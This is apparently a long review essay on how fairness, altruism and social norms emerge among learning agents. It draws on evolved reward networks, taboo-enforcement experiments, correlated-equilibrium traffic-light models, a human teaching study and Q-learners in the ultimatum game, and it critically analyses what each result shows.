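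### Evolving the reward of deep learning agents

The 2018 paper on inequity-averse agents left open whether reinforcement learners would evolve inequity aversion on their own. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) tested this in Cleanup and Harvest.

Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a much smaller *reward network*, which turned the recent rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward. Reinforcement learning changed the policy network quickly, while mutation and selection changed the reward network slowly. Selection depended only on apples collected minus fines, not on the intrinsic reward.

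The reward network computed:

u = v₁ · max(w₁ · f + b₁, 0) + v₂ · max(w₂ · f + b₂, 0)

Here f lists the five players' recent rewards, w₁ and w₂ are sets of weights for summing those rewards, and the b's and v's are single numbers. Everything except f evolves. The network can represent a dislike of being ahead. If w₁ gives the agent's own reward a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of −1/4, the first term measures how far the agent is ahead of the others' average, and a negative v₁ penalizes being ahead. It can also represent altruism, if the weights on other players' rewards and the v's are positive.

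#### Which conditions produced cooperation

Wang and colleagues trained populations of 50 agents and drew five for each game. They varied how they drew the agents and whether each agent had its own reward network.

| Reward network | Who plays together | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
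| One per agent | Cooperators with cooperators | Very good | Very good |
| One shared by all five players | Random | Very good | Very good |

The individual networks failed under random matching because an agent that found cleaning rewarding would collect fewer apples itself, so selection favoured networks whose agents left the cleaning to others.

Matching cooperators with each other protected them from such free riders. In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues ranked agents by how much they had cleaned in the last game. In Harvest, they counted agents as cooperative if they had earned less than the average player. Matching alone did not help, because without a reward network the agents had no immediate incentive to cooperate.

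In the shared design, all five players in a game used the same reward network, drawn from a separate population of networks. Policies still competed on individual earnings, but reward networks competed on the whole group's return. These groups did about as well as agents with the 2018 formula, even though players were grouped at random.

A version that used agents' expected rewards instead of their recent rewards was less stable and generally did worse. Its signals were useful only after agents had learned to predict their rewards.

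#### What evolved

The shared networks that solved the two games were different. In Cleanup, one of the two v's ended up close to zero, leaving a single working term. Wang and colleagues concluded that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding, which is altruism rather than inequity aversion. The weights inside the terms tended to be positive, so the remaining term added the players' rewards together instead of subtracting one from another. An agent with this network would be rewarded when others got apples, whether or not it had more than they did.

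In Harvest, both v's became large, with opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents needed a more complex preference to stop others from taking too many apples. From the published description, that preference could involve a comparison between players, since one term can offset the other, or it could reward collecting apples up to a point and penalize the group for going beyond it.

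Successful groups did not always have equal rewards. In Harvest, the best shared networks produced very equal rewards. In Cleanup, equality was less stable and tended to be lower, even in groups that collected many apples. Cleanup needs some agents at the river and others in the field, so an equal division is not necessarily the most productive one.

These results count against the idea that solving a social dilemma requires inequity aversion. In 2018, agents that disliked being ahead had solved Cleanup, but selection from a wider range of preferences produced a simpler one that worked about as well. It is less clear how reliably selection would produce that preference again. Wang and colleagues show how much the evolved weights varied within a population, but its members copy one another, so we cannot infer from that variation how much separate evolutionary runs would differ.

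The programmers still had a large influence, even though they no longer chose the preference. In the shared design, they selected for group return, and a preference for other players' rewards is a fairly direct way to raise it. The experiment with individual networks and matched cooperators is closer to natural selection, because each agent succeeded or failed on its own earnings. In that experiment, the programmers' influence was in deciding who played with whom.

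### Who meets whom

The shared network is an extreme case of like meeting like, with r equal to 1 in Alger's terms. A reward network that makes agents clean is always among copies of itself, so no free rider with a different network can exploit it. With individual networks and random matching, r is close to 0, and selection favors selfishness.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to build this resemblance into the reward. Each agent has a simple genetic code and receives part of other agents' rewards, in proportion to how similar their codes are. Suppose two agents share three of four genes and each adds 0.75 of the other's payoff to its own. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 2.25 = 5.25, compared with 5 for defecting. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting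 1.75, so cooperation is now the better choice in both cases. However, this rule favours relatives, and the designers chose it. In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues and Wei and colleagues were also still giving their agents preferences instead of evolving them.

In Brosnan's cooperation hypothesis about animals, the value of a social preference also depends on who meets whom. In her account, disliking a smaller reward than its partner's benefits an animal because it leaves and finds a fairer partner. Cooperators then tend to end up together, as they did in the matched version of Cleanup.

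But the two explanations predict different preferences. Animals have to detect greedy partners themselves, whereas Wang and colleagues did the sorting for their agents, which could not refuse or leave a partner. Agents protected from free riders can safely be altruists, so the Cleanup result is weak evidence about what would evolve among agents that had to find and keep good partners themselves. To test the cooperation hypothesis more directly, researchers could let agents leave a partner at some loss to themselves and see whether selection still favours altruism, or whether the reward network begins to penalize getting less than the partner.

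## Norms learned from punishment and example, 2022 to 2026

Agents can also learn rules from one another within a lifetime, by noticing what others punish or by copying their choices. In experiments, groups of reinforcement learners have maintained rules, some of them pointless, about which berries to eat or plant. People have also learned to turn down money because a stranger would have done so. These results explain why groups have norms better than they explain why those norms would be fair.

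### When a regularity is a norm

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a norm as a scheme that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved acts, which the group then enforces. If two agents in a Cleanup group always clean the river while three others eat, the group has a stable division of labour but not necessarily a norm. Inequity-averse agents in Harvest had enforcement but no such scheme. Each had a reason to fine agents that were ahead of it, so the same act could draw a fine from a poor neighbour but not from a rich one.

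Fruit flies can share a mating preference without enforcing it. After watching another female mate, females come to prefer males of the same colour as her partner, and this preference can spread and become a local tradition. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* raises the question of whether this is enough for normativity. It is not enough by Köster's definition, because no fly punishes another for choosing differently.

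*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of groups of language models, adds that populations in different underlying states can behave identically. For example, everyone in a shop might queue because they expect trouble if they push in, or because the shop is nearly empty and they barely have to wait. An observer has to see what happens when somebody pushes in to tell these apart.

### Punishing a harmless act

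Köster and colleagues trained populations of 12 agents. In each game, eight of them gathered berries together. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one type was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent got only 1 point for every later berry. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it could not easily learn which one was poisonous.

Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. In some populations, the researchers made certain berries taboo. An agent that ate a taboo berry appeared to the others, but not to itself, to change colour, and any agent that hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20.

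| Condition | Taboo berries | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | Kept eating the poisonous berry |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | Avoided it |
| Silly rule | The poisonous one and a harmless one | Avoided both, and avoided the poisonous one more |

The taboo works because punishment follows the act much sooner than the poison does. An agent gains 4 points for eating a taboo berry and loses 35 if it is hit, so even an agent with nothing else to eat should leave the berry alone once the chance of a hit exceeds about 11%. This threshold is the same whether or not the berry is harmful.

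Halfway through training, groups with the silly rule were scoring higher than groups with only the important one, even after counting the 20 points the group lost overall with each punishment. Köster and colleagues compared 15 populations of each kind over ten stages of training. The difference was significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth stages, but only in the fourth and fifth after they corrected for making ten comparisons. The silly rule therefore sped up learning, but there is no good evidence that it raised groups' scores permanently.

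The order in which agents learned helps explain the benefit. They first stopped shooting at unmarked agents, then became better at catching marked ones, and only then began eating fewer taboo berries. A second taboo gave them more offenders to practise catching, which takes the same skill whatever the offence, but agents have to learn separately which berries to avoid.

To check this, the researchers took agents out of the group, stopped their learning and put each one in a room containing only one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. In the important-rule condition, populations that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). The correlation was weaker and not significant in the silly-rule condition (r = −0.39, p = 0.15).

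The design made enforcement skills easy to transfer, because both offences produced the same change of colour and the same reward for punishing. Real offences rarely look so alike, and someone good at spotting theft may be no better than anyone else at spotting bad table manners.

Even so, the experiment shows that enforcement can stabilise a rule regardless of what it forbids. With the same mark and the same reward, a taboo on equal shares should be as easy to maintain as a taboo on unequal ones. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1992 that punishment can sustain cooperation "or anything else" in a sizeable group. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, a later game-theory paper, describes how norms tend to form "whatever their content may be".

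The agents that Köster and colleagues trained learned to enforce and obey rules, but did not invent any. The researchers acknowledge that they supplied both the taboos and the large reward for punishing, and that they have not shown that punishment would evolve.

### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021; journal version 2023), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues let the agents learn for themselves what to punish. Each agent had a *classifier*, a small network that predicted from the scene in front of the agent whether the group would punish the other agent in view. The classifier learned from a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, and whether it did.

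The agents also had a built-in motive to punish as the group did. An agent that punished got a bonus if its classifier predicted punishment, and a penalty twice as large if the classifier did not. An agent that did not punish got neither.

In the main game, 16 agents ate red, green and blue berries, and could replant a berry patch in a different colour. Each colour grew faster the more of it there was, so the group did best by planting only one colour. But planting took time away from eating, and half the agents got 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half got 2 points for green. The second game was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which agents had to concentrate on cleaning the same kind.

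Groups with classifiers coordinated better and earned more in both games. Over 20 runs of the berry game, the leading colour took up more than half of the patches on average. Total punishment did not fall in either game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom the agents punished. Agents that planted the leading colour were less likely to be punished than agents that planted another colour or only ate. The groups therefore had a shared classification and sanctions that followed it, which are the two parts of a norm.

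Different runs settled on different colours. If agents happened to plant a little more blue early on and punish those who did not, their classifiers learned the pattern and the bonus reinforced it. Blue was a common outcome, although no agent liked blue berries best.

| Norm | Points per berry for agents that like red | Points per berry for agents that like green |
|---|---|---|
| Plant red | 2 | 1 |
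| Plant green | 1 | 2 |
| Plant blue | 1 | 1 |

Blue is the only norm that gives both halves of the group the same reward per berry. It is also the worst, since moving to red or green would help half the agents without hurting the others. Groups reached it by accident, not because any agent objected to inequality, so equal rewards here are not a sign of a fairness norm.

#### What the designers supplied

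Vinitsky and colleagues did not specify which norm the agents would learn, but they built in much of what sustained it. They gave the agents a motive to punish with the group, supplied the public record, and decided which act counted as a punishment. They also stopped the classifiers from learning after a fixed number of steps. When the classifiers kept learning in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell back, possibly because once agents stop committing an offence, the classifiers receive no new examples of it and stop classifying it as one.

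The public record also mattered, though less. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without classifiers but worse than those with the full record.

The agents' colours limited which norms they could learn. An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted or the pollution it had last cleaned, and tended to turn grey if it ate without working. A classifier whose input was a single image could learn to associate grey agents with disapproval, but it could not detect how much each agent had eaten in total. The agents therefore could not learn a norm of equal division, and the closest they could learn was a norm against shirking. Vinitsky and colleagues also warn that in some games their design might produce only harmful or "deeply unfair norms".

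#### Newcomers

A norm can outlast the agents that started it only if newcomers learn it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn norms as newcomers, using 50 arbitrary norms, 11 of which concerned the allocation of shared resources, such as the order in which agents may claim seats. A model spent 200 steps running errands among scripted agents, and a red cross appeared on any agent that broke the norm. The model then had to complete new errands in which the shortest route always broke the norm.

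The seven models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best of them finished its errands without a violation 55.3% of the time. The models sometimes corrected themselves after their own violations, but they learned little from watching other agents comply or receive a red cross. Newer models may do better. Vinitsky's agents did not have this difficulty, because they were trained directly on everyone's punishments.

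### Norms as shared signals

Some norms need no punishment, because obeying them is in each person's interest as long as others obey too. In *Social norms as choreography*, Gintis treats norms as signals that coordinate people's behaviour, as traffic lights do. The result is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each person receives a signal and cannot gain by ignoring it if the others follow theirs.

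In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) presents a simplified version of a theory that Morsky and Akçay published in 2019 and applies it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing and each can stop or go.

| | B stops | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 3.5 |
| **A goes** | 3.5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without a signal, in the equilibrium that treats both drivers alike, each stops at random two-thirds of the time and averages 2.33. Suppose traffic lights show red to both drivers with probability b, and otherwise show green to one of them, chosen at random. A driver with a green light should go, because the other will stop. A driver with a red light can't be sure what the other will do, because the other's light is also red with probability 2b/(1 + b), and in that case going would yield 3.5 instead of 3. Stopping is still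 better if b is below one half. At that limit, each driver averages about 2.63, compared with 2.33 without the lights.

More generally, if a driver gains L more by going than by stopping when the other driver stops, the lights work only when b is below 1/(1 + 2L). The more a driver gains by exploiting one who stops, the less often the lights can signal both to stop.

In this theory, a norm is a rule for what to do at each light combined with a belief about what the other driver will do. Two lights and two actions allow four rules and four beliefs, so there are 16 possible norms. Puelma Touzel excludes the four whose rule is always to stop, although stopping would be the better choice for a driver who believed that the other always goes.

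Puelma Touzel then let each norm spread in proportion to how far its reward exceeded the average. When b was one half, nearly every starting mix of norms ended with everyone obeying the lights, but when b was one fifth, a substantial share ended with everyone going on red and stopping on green.

With the payoffs above and b at one fifth, a population that obeys the lights averages 2.4, and a population that does the opposite averages 1.8. But a lone driver who obeys the lights among people who do the opposite averages 1.4, so the worse norm persists once it is common, and the norm a population settles on depends on which one was common at the start.

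#### Are fair norms more stable?

The theory does not show that selection favours fair norms. The two drivers do equally well on average because Puelma Touzel assumed that the signals treat them alike. Without that assumption, obeying unfair lights can also be an equilibrium. Suppose exactly one driver gets a green light each time, and nine times out of ten it is A. B still does best by stopping on red, since she gets 1 instead of 0. A averages 3.25 and B averages 1.25. Lights that favoured neither would give each of them 2.25, for the same total. Obeying those lights is also an equilibrium, but B cannot bring it about by disobeying the unfair ones alone.

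A dislike of being behind could lead B to ignore the unfair lights. If she applies the Fehr–Schmidt formula to these averages, the unfair lights are worth 1.25 − 2α to her. If she always goes, she averages 0.35 and A averages 0.1. With an α above about 0.5, which is close to the human average, she would rather ignore the red lights. She would have no such reason to ignore the fair lights, because over many crossings they leave her level with A. A fairness preference can therefore help determine which norms a group can keep, but the preference itself has to come from somewhere else.

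*Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices* cites evidence that norms giving people different shares according to their group persist in some real communities, while other communities divide goods equally.

### Teaching people to reject a larger share

People sometimes learn from one another to dislike inequality. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this, each with 200 people in the United States. The experiments focused especially on offers that give the responder more than half, which people rarely reject.

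Participants first played the ultimatum game as responders, with offers from 10% to 90% of the sum. They then made decisions for another responder, called the Teacher, and learned after each one whether the Teacher would have accepted or rejected the offer. For half of the participants, the Teacher rejected only offers below 50%. For the others, the Teacher also tended to reject offers above 50%. Finally, they played for themselves again. The Teacher and the proposers were fictitious.

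Participants whose Teacher turned down large shares became more likely to do the same. Their rejection rate rose 10 percentage points more than the other group's for offers of 70%, and 15 points more for offers of 90%. They also came to rate these offers about one point less fair on a seven-point scale.

In the second experiment, participants never learned what the Teacher thought of the most extreme offers. Rejections of the 90% offer still rose by 12 points more in the group whose Teacher had rejected the 70% offer, so participants had learned something more general than how to respond to each offer.

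The researchers compared seven models of how participants learned the Teacher's wishes. In the best-fitting model, participants estimated the Teacher's α and β. Accepting 70 out of 100 is worth 70 − 40β to the Teacher, so a Teacher who rejects it must have a β above 1.75. Rejecting 90 requires a β above only 1.125, so anyone who rejects 70 should also reject 90. Models in which participants learned a response to each offer by reinforcement fitted less well, including one in which they could generalise to similar offers. The comparison covers only the stage at which participants decided for the Teacher, so it does not explain why they later gave up their own money.

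Both thresholds are above 1, the upper limit that Fehr and Schmidt considered plausible for β. Participants who rejected large shares may therefore have been following a rule about which offers to refuse, without disliking being ahead that strongly.

The experiment also had no neutral Teacher, so some of the difference between the groups could have arisen because the other participants had a Teacher who accepted large shares and learned to do the same. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier study with an indifferent teacher found little change in rejections, but that study concerned offers below half. Either way, people's willingness to reject large shares depended on whose preferences they had learned. This is not yet a norm, because participants knew only one person's preferences and had no reason to think others shared them.

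### What varies and what recurs

The content of the rules in these studies depended heavily on history. Early accidents determined which berry a group planted, the starting mix of norms determined what a red light meant, and a Teacher changed how people responded to a generous offer. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that societies also differ substantially in their informal rules about how to enforce norms.

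Across these studies, agents learned to coordinate and to punish those who broke the pattern, and they usually earned more as a result. But Köster's agents got points for punishing offenders, and Vinitsky's had a built-in motive to punish with the group. Their results show that agents with such motives tend to settle on some norm, but not that learning agents in general would develop the motives.

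People's dislike of getting less than others seems to depend less on teaching than their dislike of getting more. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dislike of getting less appears at about age four, while the dislike of getting more appears at about eight and is uncommon even among adults. Equal division might still recur among machines without teaching if the payoffs favour it. Researchers have tested this possibility with simple learning programs that bargain over a sum.

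## Fair splits learned from payoffs alone, 2024 to 2026

Two simple learning programs that bargain over the same sum for long enough often end up dividing it in half, even though neither is rewarded for equality. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, found this in the ultimatum game and concluded that pursuing long-term reward is enough to explain how fairness emerges. Whether these equal splits are more than successful haggling depends on why the responder turns down low offers.

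### Q-learning

Zheng and colleagues used *Q-learning*, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps a table with a row for each situation, or *state*, and a column for each action. Each entry, or *Q-value*, estimates how much reward will follow from taking that action in that state, with later rewards counting for less. The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q-value for its current state, but sometimes acts at random to discover better options.

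After each round, the learner updates the entry it has just used:

new value = (1 − η) · old value + η · (reward + γ · best value in the next state)

The learning rate η sets how much the latest round overwrites earlier experience, so a learner with a high η is forgetful. A learner with a low discount factor γ is short-sighted because it gives little weight to future payoffs.

In this version of the ultimatum game, the sum is 1 and the proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. Without seeing the offer, the responder chooses one of the same three amounts as the smallest share it will accept. If the offer is lower than this demand, both get nothing. The state is the previous round's offer and demand, which gives a table of nine rows and three columns. The players take turns as proposer, and each has a separate table for each role.

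Suppose the last round had a low offer and a low demand, and the responder now demands half. Its table gives this action a value of 4. The proposer offers 0.3 again, so the deal fails and the responder gets nothing. If the best value in the next state is 5, η is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the new value is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 4.05. The value of demanding half rises slightly, although the demand earned nothing, because it led to a state in which the responder expects better offers. With a γ of 0.1, the same failure would have lowered the value to 3.65.

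### How the even split takes over

The players acted at random 1% of the time. Zheng and colleagues ran each simulation for 100 million rounds, measured the players' choices over another 1,000, and averaged the results of 100 simulations. With η at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the even split made up roughly 80% to 85% of play and the low offer made up most of the rest, while offers of 0.8 almost disappeared.

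Other learning settings gave different results. The table describes simulations in which players acted at random 10% of the time.

| Learning rate η | Discount factor γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly even splits, some low offers |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Low offers and low demands |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | A mixture, including half offered to responders that would take less |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders take anything; proposers choose almost at random |

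Short-sighted learners with good memories therefore settle on the low offer. Forgetful learners also tend towards it, but less consistently, because each new round overwrites most of what they had learned.

The even split takes over in two phases. In roughly the first 60,000 rounds, the players abandon combinations that produce no deal. Demands for 0.8 disappear first, since only one of the three offers satisfies them. Proposers then have no reason to offer 0.8, so they stop. Low offers paired with demands for half also disappear, because they always fail. This leaves three combinations: a low offer with a low demand, an offer of half with a demand for half, and an offer of half with a low demand.

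In the second phase, pairs that combine an offer of half with a low demand shift to one of the other two combinations. The responder gets 0.5 whether it demands 0.3 or 0.5, so it has no reason to raise its demand. Eventually the proposer tries offering 0.3, succeeds, and keeps 0.7 instead of 0.5. The responder may then try demanding 0.5. If the proposer raises its offer, the pair settles on the even split. If it doesn't, the responder earns nothing and goes back to accepting 0.3.

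Once a pair settles on either split, repetition reinforces it, and random actions rarely dislodge it. The 80% to 85% figure therefore mostly reflects the share of pairs that settled on the even split, not how often a typical pair divided the sum equally.

### When refusing pays

A short calculation shows why patience matters. Suppose a responder can accept a low offer l in every round, or refuse for k rounds until the proposer gives in and then get 0.5 in every round. Refusing is worth more if:

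γᵏ · 0.5 > l

With γ at 0.9 and l at 0.3, the responder gains by refusing if the proposer gives in after four or fewer refusals. With γ at 0.1, the responder loses more from even one refusal than it can gain.

The same calculation roughly predicts how the results change with the size of the low offer, if γ stays at 0.9.

| Low offer | Refusals that still pay | Even splits in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
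| 0.1 | Up to 15 | Nearly all |
| 0.25 | Up to 6 | About 80% |
| 0.45 | None; one refusal breaks even | About half |

Zheng and colleagues also found that even and low splits were about equally common with a low offer of 0.3, a γ of 0.6 and an η of 0.12. A single refusal breaks even there too, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The match may be partly coincidence, because the calculation ignores how readily the proposer gives in. But it suggests that the responder's refusals depend on what refusing earns it, and the calculation has no term for the proposer's payoff.

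Mathematical models without Q-learning give similar results. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, analysed a game with only two possible offers, half and a very small share. Only the small share is evolutionarily stable when players meet once, but the even split can resist invasion when they meet repeatedly. This happens, for example, when proposers offer whatever the responder demanded last time and responders always demand half. A responder that accepts the small share is then offered it again in the next round, so it benefits from rejecting it.

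### What the even split equalises

Half is one of only three possible offers, so the learners cannot settle on 0.4 or 0.6. It also has an early advantage unrelated to equality. If responders choose their demands at random, a proposer earns an average of 0.23 by offering 0.3, 0.33 by offering 0.5 and 0.2 by offering 0.8. Half would still be the best offer with many more options. If demands were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an offer of p would succeed with probability p and leave the proposer 1 − p, so the proposer would earn p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is one half.

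Replacing the middle offer of 0.5 with 0.6 would test whether equality matters. A responder with a γ of 0.9 would gain by refusing 0.3 as many as six times if it then got 0.6, and the proposer would earn more by keeping 0.4 than by getting nothing. The pair could therefore settle on an unequal split by the same process. Zheng and colleagues varied the low and high offers but always kept the middle offer at half.

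Another problem is that the players alternate roles, so an even split equalises each round without making their totals any more equal. If both players always offer 0.3 and accept it, each gets 0.7 in one round and 0.3 in the next, which averages 0.5, the same as if they always split evenly. Anyone who cared only about total earnings would therefore have no reason to prefer the even split.

The learners can still come to prefer an even split because Zheng and colleagues give each role its own table. In the mathematical appendix, they value each role by its own future rewards alone, as if a player that is responder now would be responder in every later round. In the responder's table, 0.5 therefore ranks above 0.3, although the player will get the 0.2 difference back when it is proposer. A learner with one table for its combined earnings might behave quite differently.

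The version with *fixed roles* avoids this problem, since constant low offers leave one player with 0.7 and the other with 0.3 every time. Even splits were again common, though less so as the low offer approached half. This is better evidence of fair behaviour because even splits make total earnings more equal. But the results hardly differed from those with alternating or random roles, where total earnings would even out over time even with constant low offers. If the learners had been responding to inequality in total earnings, fixed roles should have made more difference.

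Zheng and colleagues also placed 50 players along a line, each playing against its two nearest neighbours. The players chose the even split more than 80% of the time. However, each player kept separate tables for each neighbour, so the setup is closer to a chain of separate two-player games than to a society. The result does not show that a fairness norm can spread, because a player that learned to refuse low offers from one neighbour could not apply this to the other, and no player punished unfairness towards a third party.

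### Preference, tactic or habit

A responder that refuses an offer of 0.3 gives up reward, as an inequity-averse person might. But these refusals tend to bring better offers, so they do not by themselves show a preference for fairness. They also largely disappear in learners that give little weight to the future, as we would expect if refusing were a bargaining tactic. Someone who simply disliked unequal deals would refuse them even if they cared little about the future.

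Even "tactic" may overstate what the learners do. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) studied pairs of Q-learners that set prices for two simulated firms. Each learner chose among 15 prices and could see both firms' previous prices. The pairs learned to charge well above the competitive level. When the experimenters forced one firm to cut its price for a round, the other usually cut its price too, and then both returned to high prices. Earlier researchers had interpreted this pattern as punishment for undercutting.

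Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning in 1,024 trained pairs and found little sign of a rule for punishing rivals. In 960 pairs, the other firm also lowered its price after a forced price *increase*. In 914 pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so the pair would have recovered from any disturbance. When the researchers rematched learners across pairs, prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly), which shows that the learners' coordination depended on their original partners.

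The ultimatum learners might have a similar habit. They also respond to the previous round's actions, and after most disturbances they return to either the even or the low split. But they probably had more chance to learn a genuine tactic. Their tables have 27 entries, compared with 3,375 for the pricing agents, and they never stopped exploring. An exploring proposer makes a low offer about once in 300 rounds, or hundreds of thousands of times in a full simulation. Pairing responders with unfamiliar proposers while learning is off would show whether they still reject offers below half.

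#### A test after training

To distinguish a preference from a tactic, researchers could train a responder in the repeated game and then offer it 0.3 in a one-shot ultimatum game, where refusing cannot improve later offers. Refusal in an impunity game would suggest a habit, since even an inequity-averse responder should accept there, as the capuchin calculation showed.

| Reason for refusing | One-shot ultimatum game | Impunity game |
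|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion (Fehr–Schmidt α above 0.75) | Refuses 0.3 | Accepts 0.3 |
| Bargaining tactic | Accepts | Accepts |
| Habit | Refuses | Refuses |

An impunity game alone would not separate a preference from a tactic, because the responder should accept in both cases.

A trained Q-learner could be tested by letting it keep learning over many one-shot games, each with a new proposer, and leaving future rewards out of the update. Freezing it and giving it one low offer would not be enough, because its table records only the last offer and demand. It therefore cannot recognise that the game is one-shot, and may refuse the offer out of habit.

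Suppose a learner initially values demanding half at 5, the discounted value of receiving 0.5 in every future round when γ is 0.9. If every proposer offers 0.3 and η is 0.1, each refusal reduces this value by a tenth. After 27 refusals in the same state, it is below 0.3, the reward for accepting, and the learner should stop refusing. If the learner's reward included a Fehr–Schmidt penalty with an α of 1, it would get 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 for accepting and 0 for refusing, so it would keep refusing.

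Zheng and colleagues did not run this test, but the outcome is fairly predictable because each learner's reward contains only its own payoff. The test would be more informative for agents whose reward is harder to interpret, such as those with evolved reward networks.

Another option is to tell the learners when the game will end. If refusals are a tactic, they should become rarer towards the last round, when few better offers are left to gain. Pricing agents in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024), which used a neural network instead of a table, behaved similarly. They kept prices high for most of each episode, then undercut each other near the end, when neither could retaliate any longer.

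In experiments with people, refusals look more like a preference. Buskens and colleagues randomly rematched participants after every game and told proposers nothing about their earnings until all 48 games were over, so proposers could not learn from refusals and responders could not build a reputation. Responders still refused many unfair offers in the ultimatum game. They might have brought this habit from everyday life, where refusing a bad deal is often useful, but a simple habit should also have led them to refuse unfair offers in the impunity game, and they rarely did.

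### Patience, information and a reward for fairness

In February 2026, members of the same group surveyed this research in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues). They report that a low learning rate and a high discount factor also favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and trust in a game where one player invests money with another. If the same settings produce fair splits, cooperation and trust, the cause is probably patience in repeated dealings rather than anything specific to equality. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two Q-learners earned similar amounts under most settings, but very unequal amounts near the boundary between cooperation and defection.

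The review also describes a 2025 model by Wu and colleagues that does not use the three fixed offers. Players on a grid learned whether to raise, lower or keep their current offer and demand. Fairness again increased when players valued past experience and future reward, and it was higher than in a comparable model in which players imitated successful neighbours. It also depended on the relative size of two factors, chosen by the researchers, that controlled how far players adjusted their strategies.

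The reviewers argue that these learners explain fairness without outside factors such as reputation. They acknowledge that few experiments have directly tested whether people learn this way, that other learning models can reproduce the same behaviour, and that the results can depend on what information researchers include in the state.

In September 2026, Zhang, Ou and colleagues demonstrated this last problem in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*. They fixed the players' roles and let the proposer see only its own last offer, not the responder's last demand. With no reward for fairness, both players settled on the low split and the even split disappeared. In evolutionary models based on imitation, fair offers have also depended on whether proposers know what responders accepted before. A proposer that sees the responder's last demand effectively knows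 the responder's reputation, so the outside factor that the reviewers thought unnecessary may have been present all along.

#### More pressure, lower demands

The model's main purpose was to give learners a second objective. Each player had one table for its own payoff and another for a fairness reward r, which it received whenever both players got the same amount. It chose actions by combining the values from the two tables, with a weight w between 0 and 1 on fairness and 1 − w on payoff. Fairness is therefore built into the learners, as it was in the 2018 inequity-averse agents, but here the reward depends only on whether the payoffs are equal, so neither a split of 0.3 and 0.7 nor one of 0.49 and 0.51 earns it.

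With full information and w at zero, about 85% of offers were half. As w increased, that share rose to nearly 100%. Responders' demands changed less predictably. In simulations with r at 0.2, most responders demanded half when w was 0.2, most accepted 0.3 when w was 0.5, and most demanded half again when w was 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues describe the responders in the middle range as forgiving. A simpler explanation is that these responders no longer need to demand half to be offered half. When w is low, proposers offer less to a responder that accepts less, so demanding half protects the responder's share. Once w is above about 0.3, proposers keep offering half even to responders that would accept less, and the responder's demand matters only when a proposer makes a low offer by accident.

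If only that round counts, accepting 0.3 is worth 0.3(1 − w) to the responder. Refusing is worth 0.2w, because both players then get nothing, which counts as equal. Accepting is therefore better when w is below 0.6. For example, when w is 0.5, accepting is worth 0.15 and refusing is worth 0.10, but when w is 0.8, accepting is worth 0.06 and refusing is worth 0.16. This matches the second change in the responders' demands. As w approaches 1, responders demand 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 about equally often, because both players getting nothing is then as good as sharing the whole sum.

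Responders can therefore demand half for two reasons. The demand mainly keeps the proposer from offering less when fairness pressure is weak, but under strong pressure it also earns the responder a reward for equality. The share of responders that demand half isn't enough to determine which reason applies, or even how strongly they value fairness.

Zhang and colleagues returned to the setting where proposers could not see the responder's demand, and gave the fairness reward only to the responder. As the reward's weight or size increased, equal splits came back, although the proposer was rewarded only for its own payoff. A built-in preference for fairness in one player was enough to produce equal splits, which two purely self-interested learners had failed to reach in the same setting.

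## Do values converge across minds?

Q-learners that reach equal splits without any reward for equality seem to support the broader claim that different minds tend to arrive at similar values. This claim has at least three forms, and each needs different evidence.

One form of the convergence claim is that minds that have to cooperate will arrive at similar norms, whatever they are made of. *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, a forum essay, suggests that morality might emerge among AI agents that have to coordinate, though this isn't guaranteed. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* goes further, treating cooperation as the normal outcome in complex adaptive systems and defection as a pathological exception.

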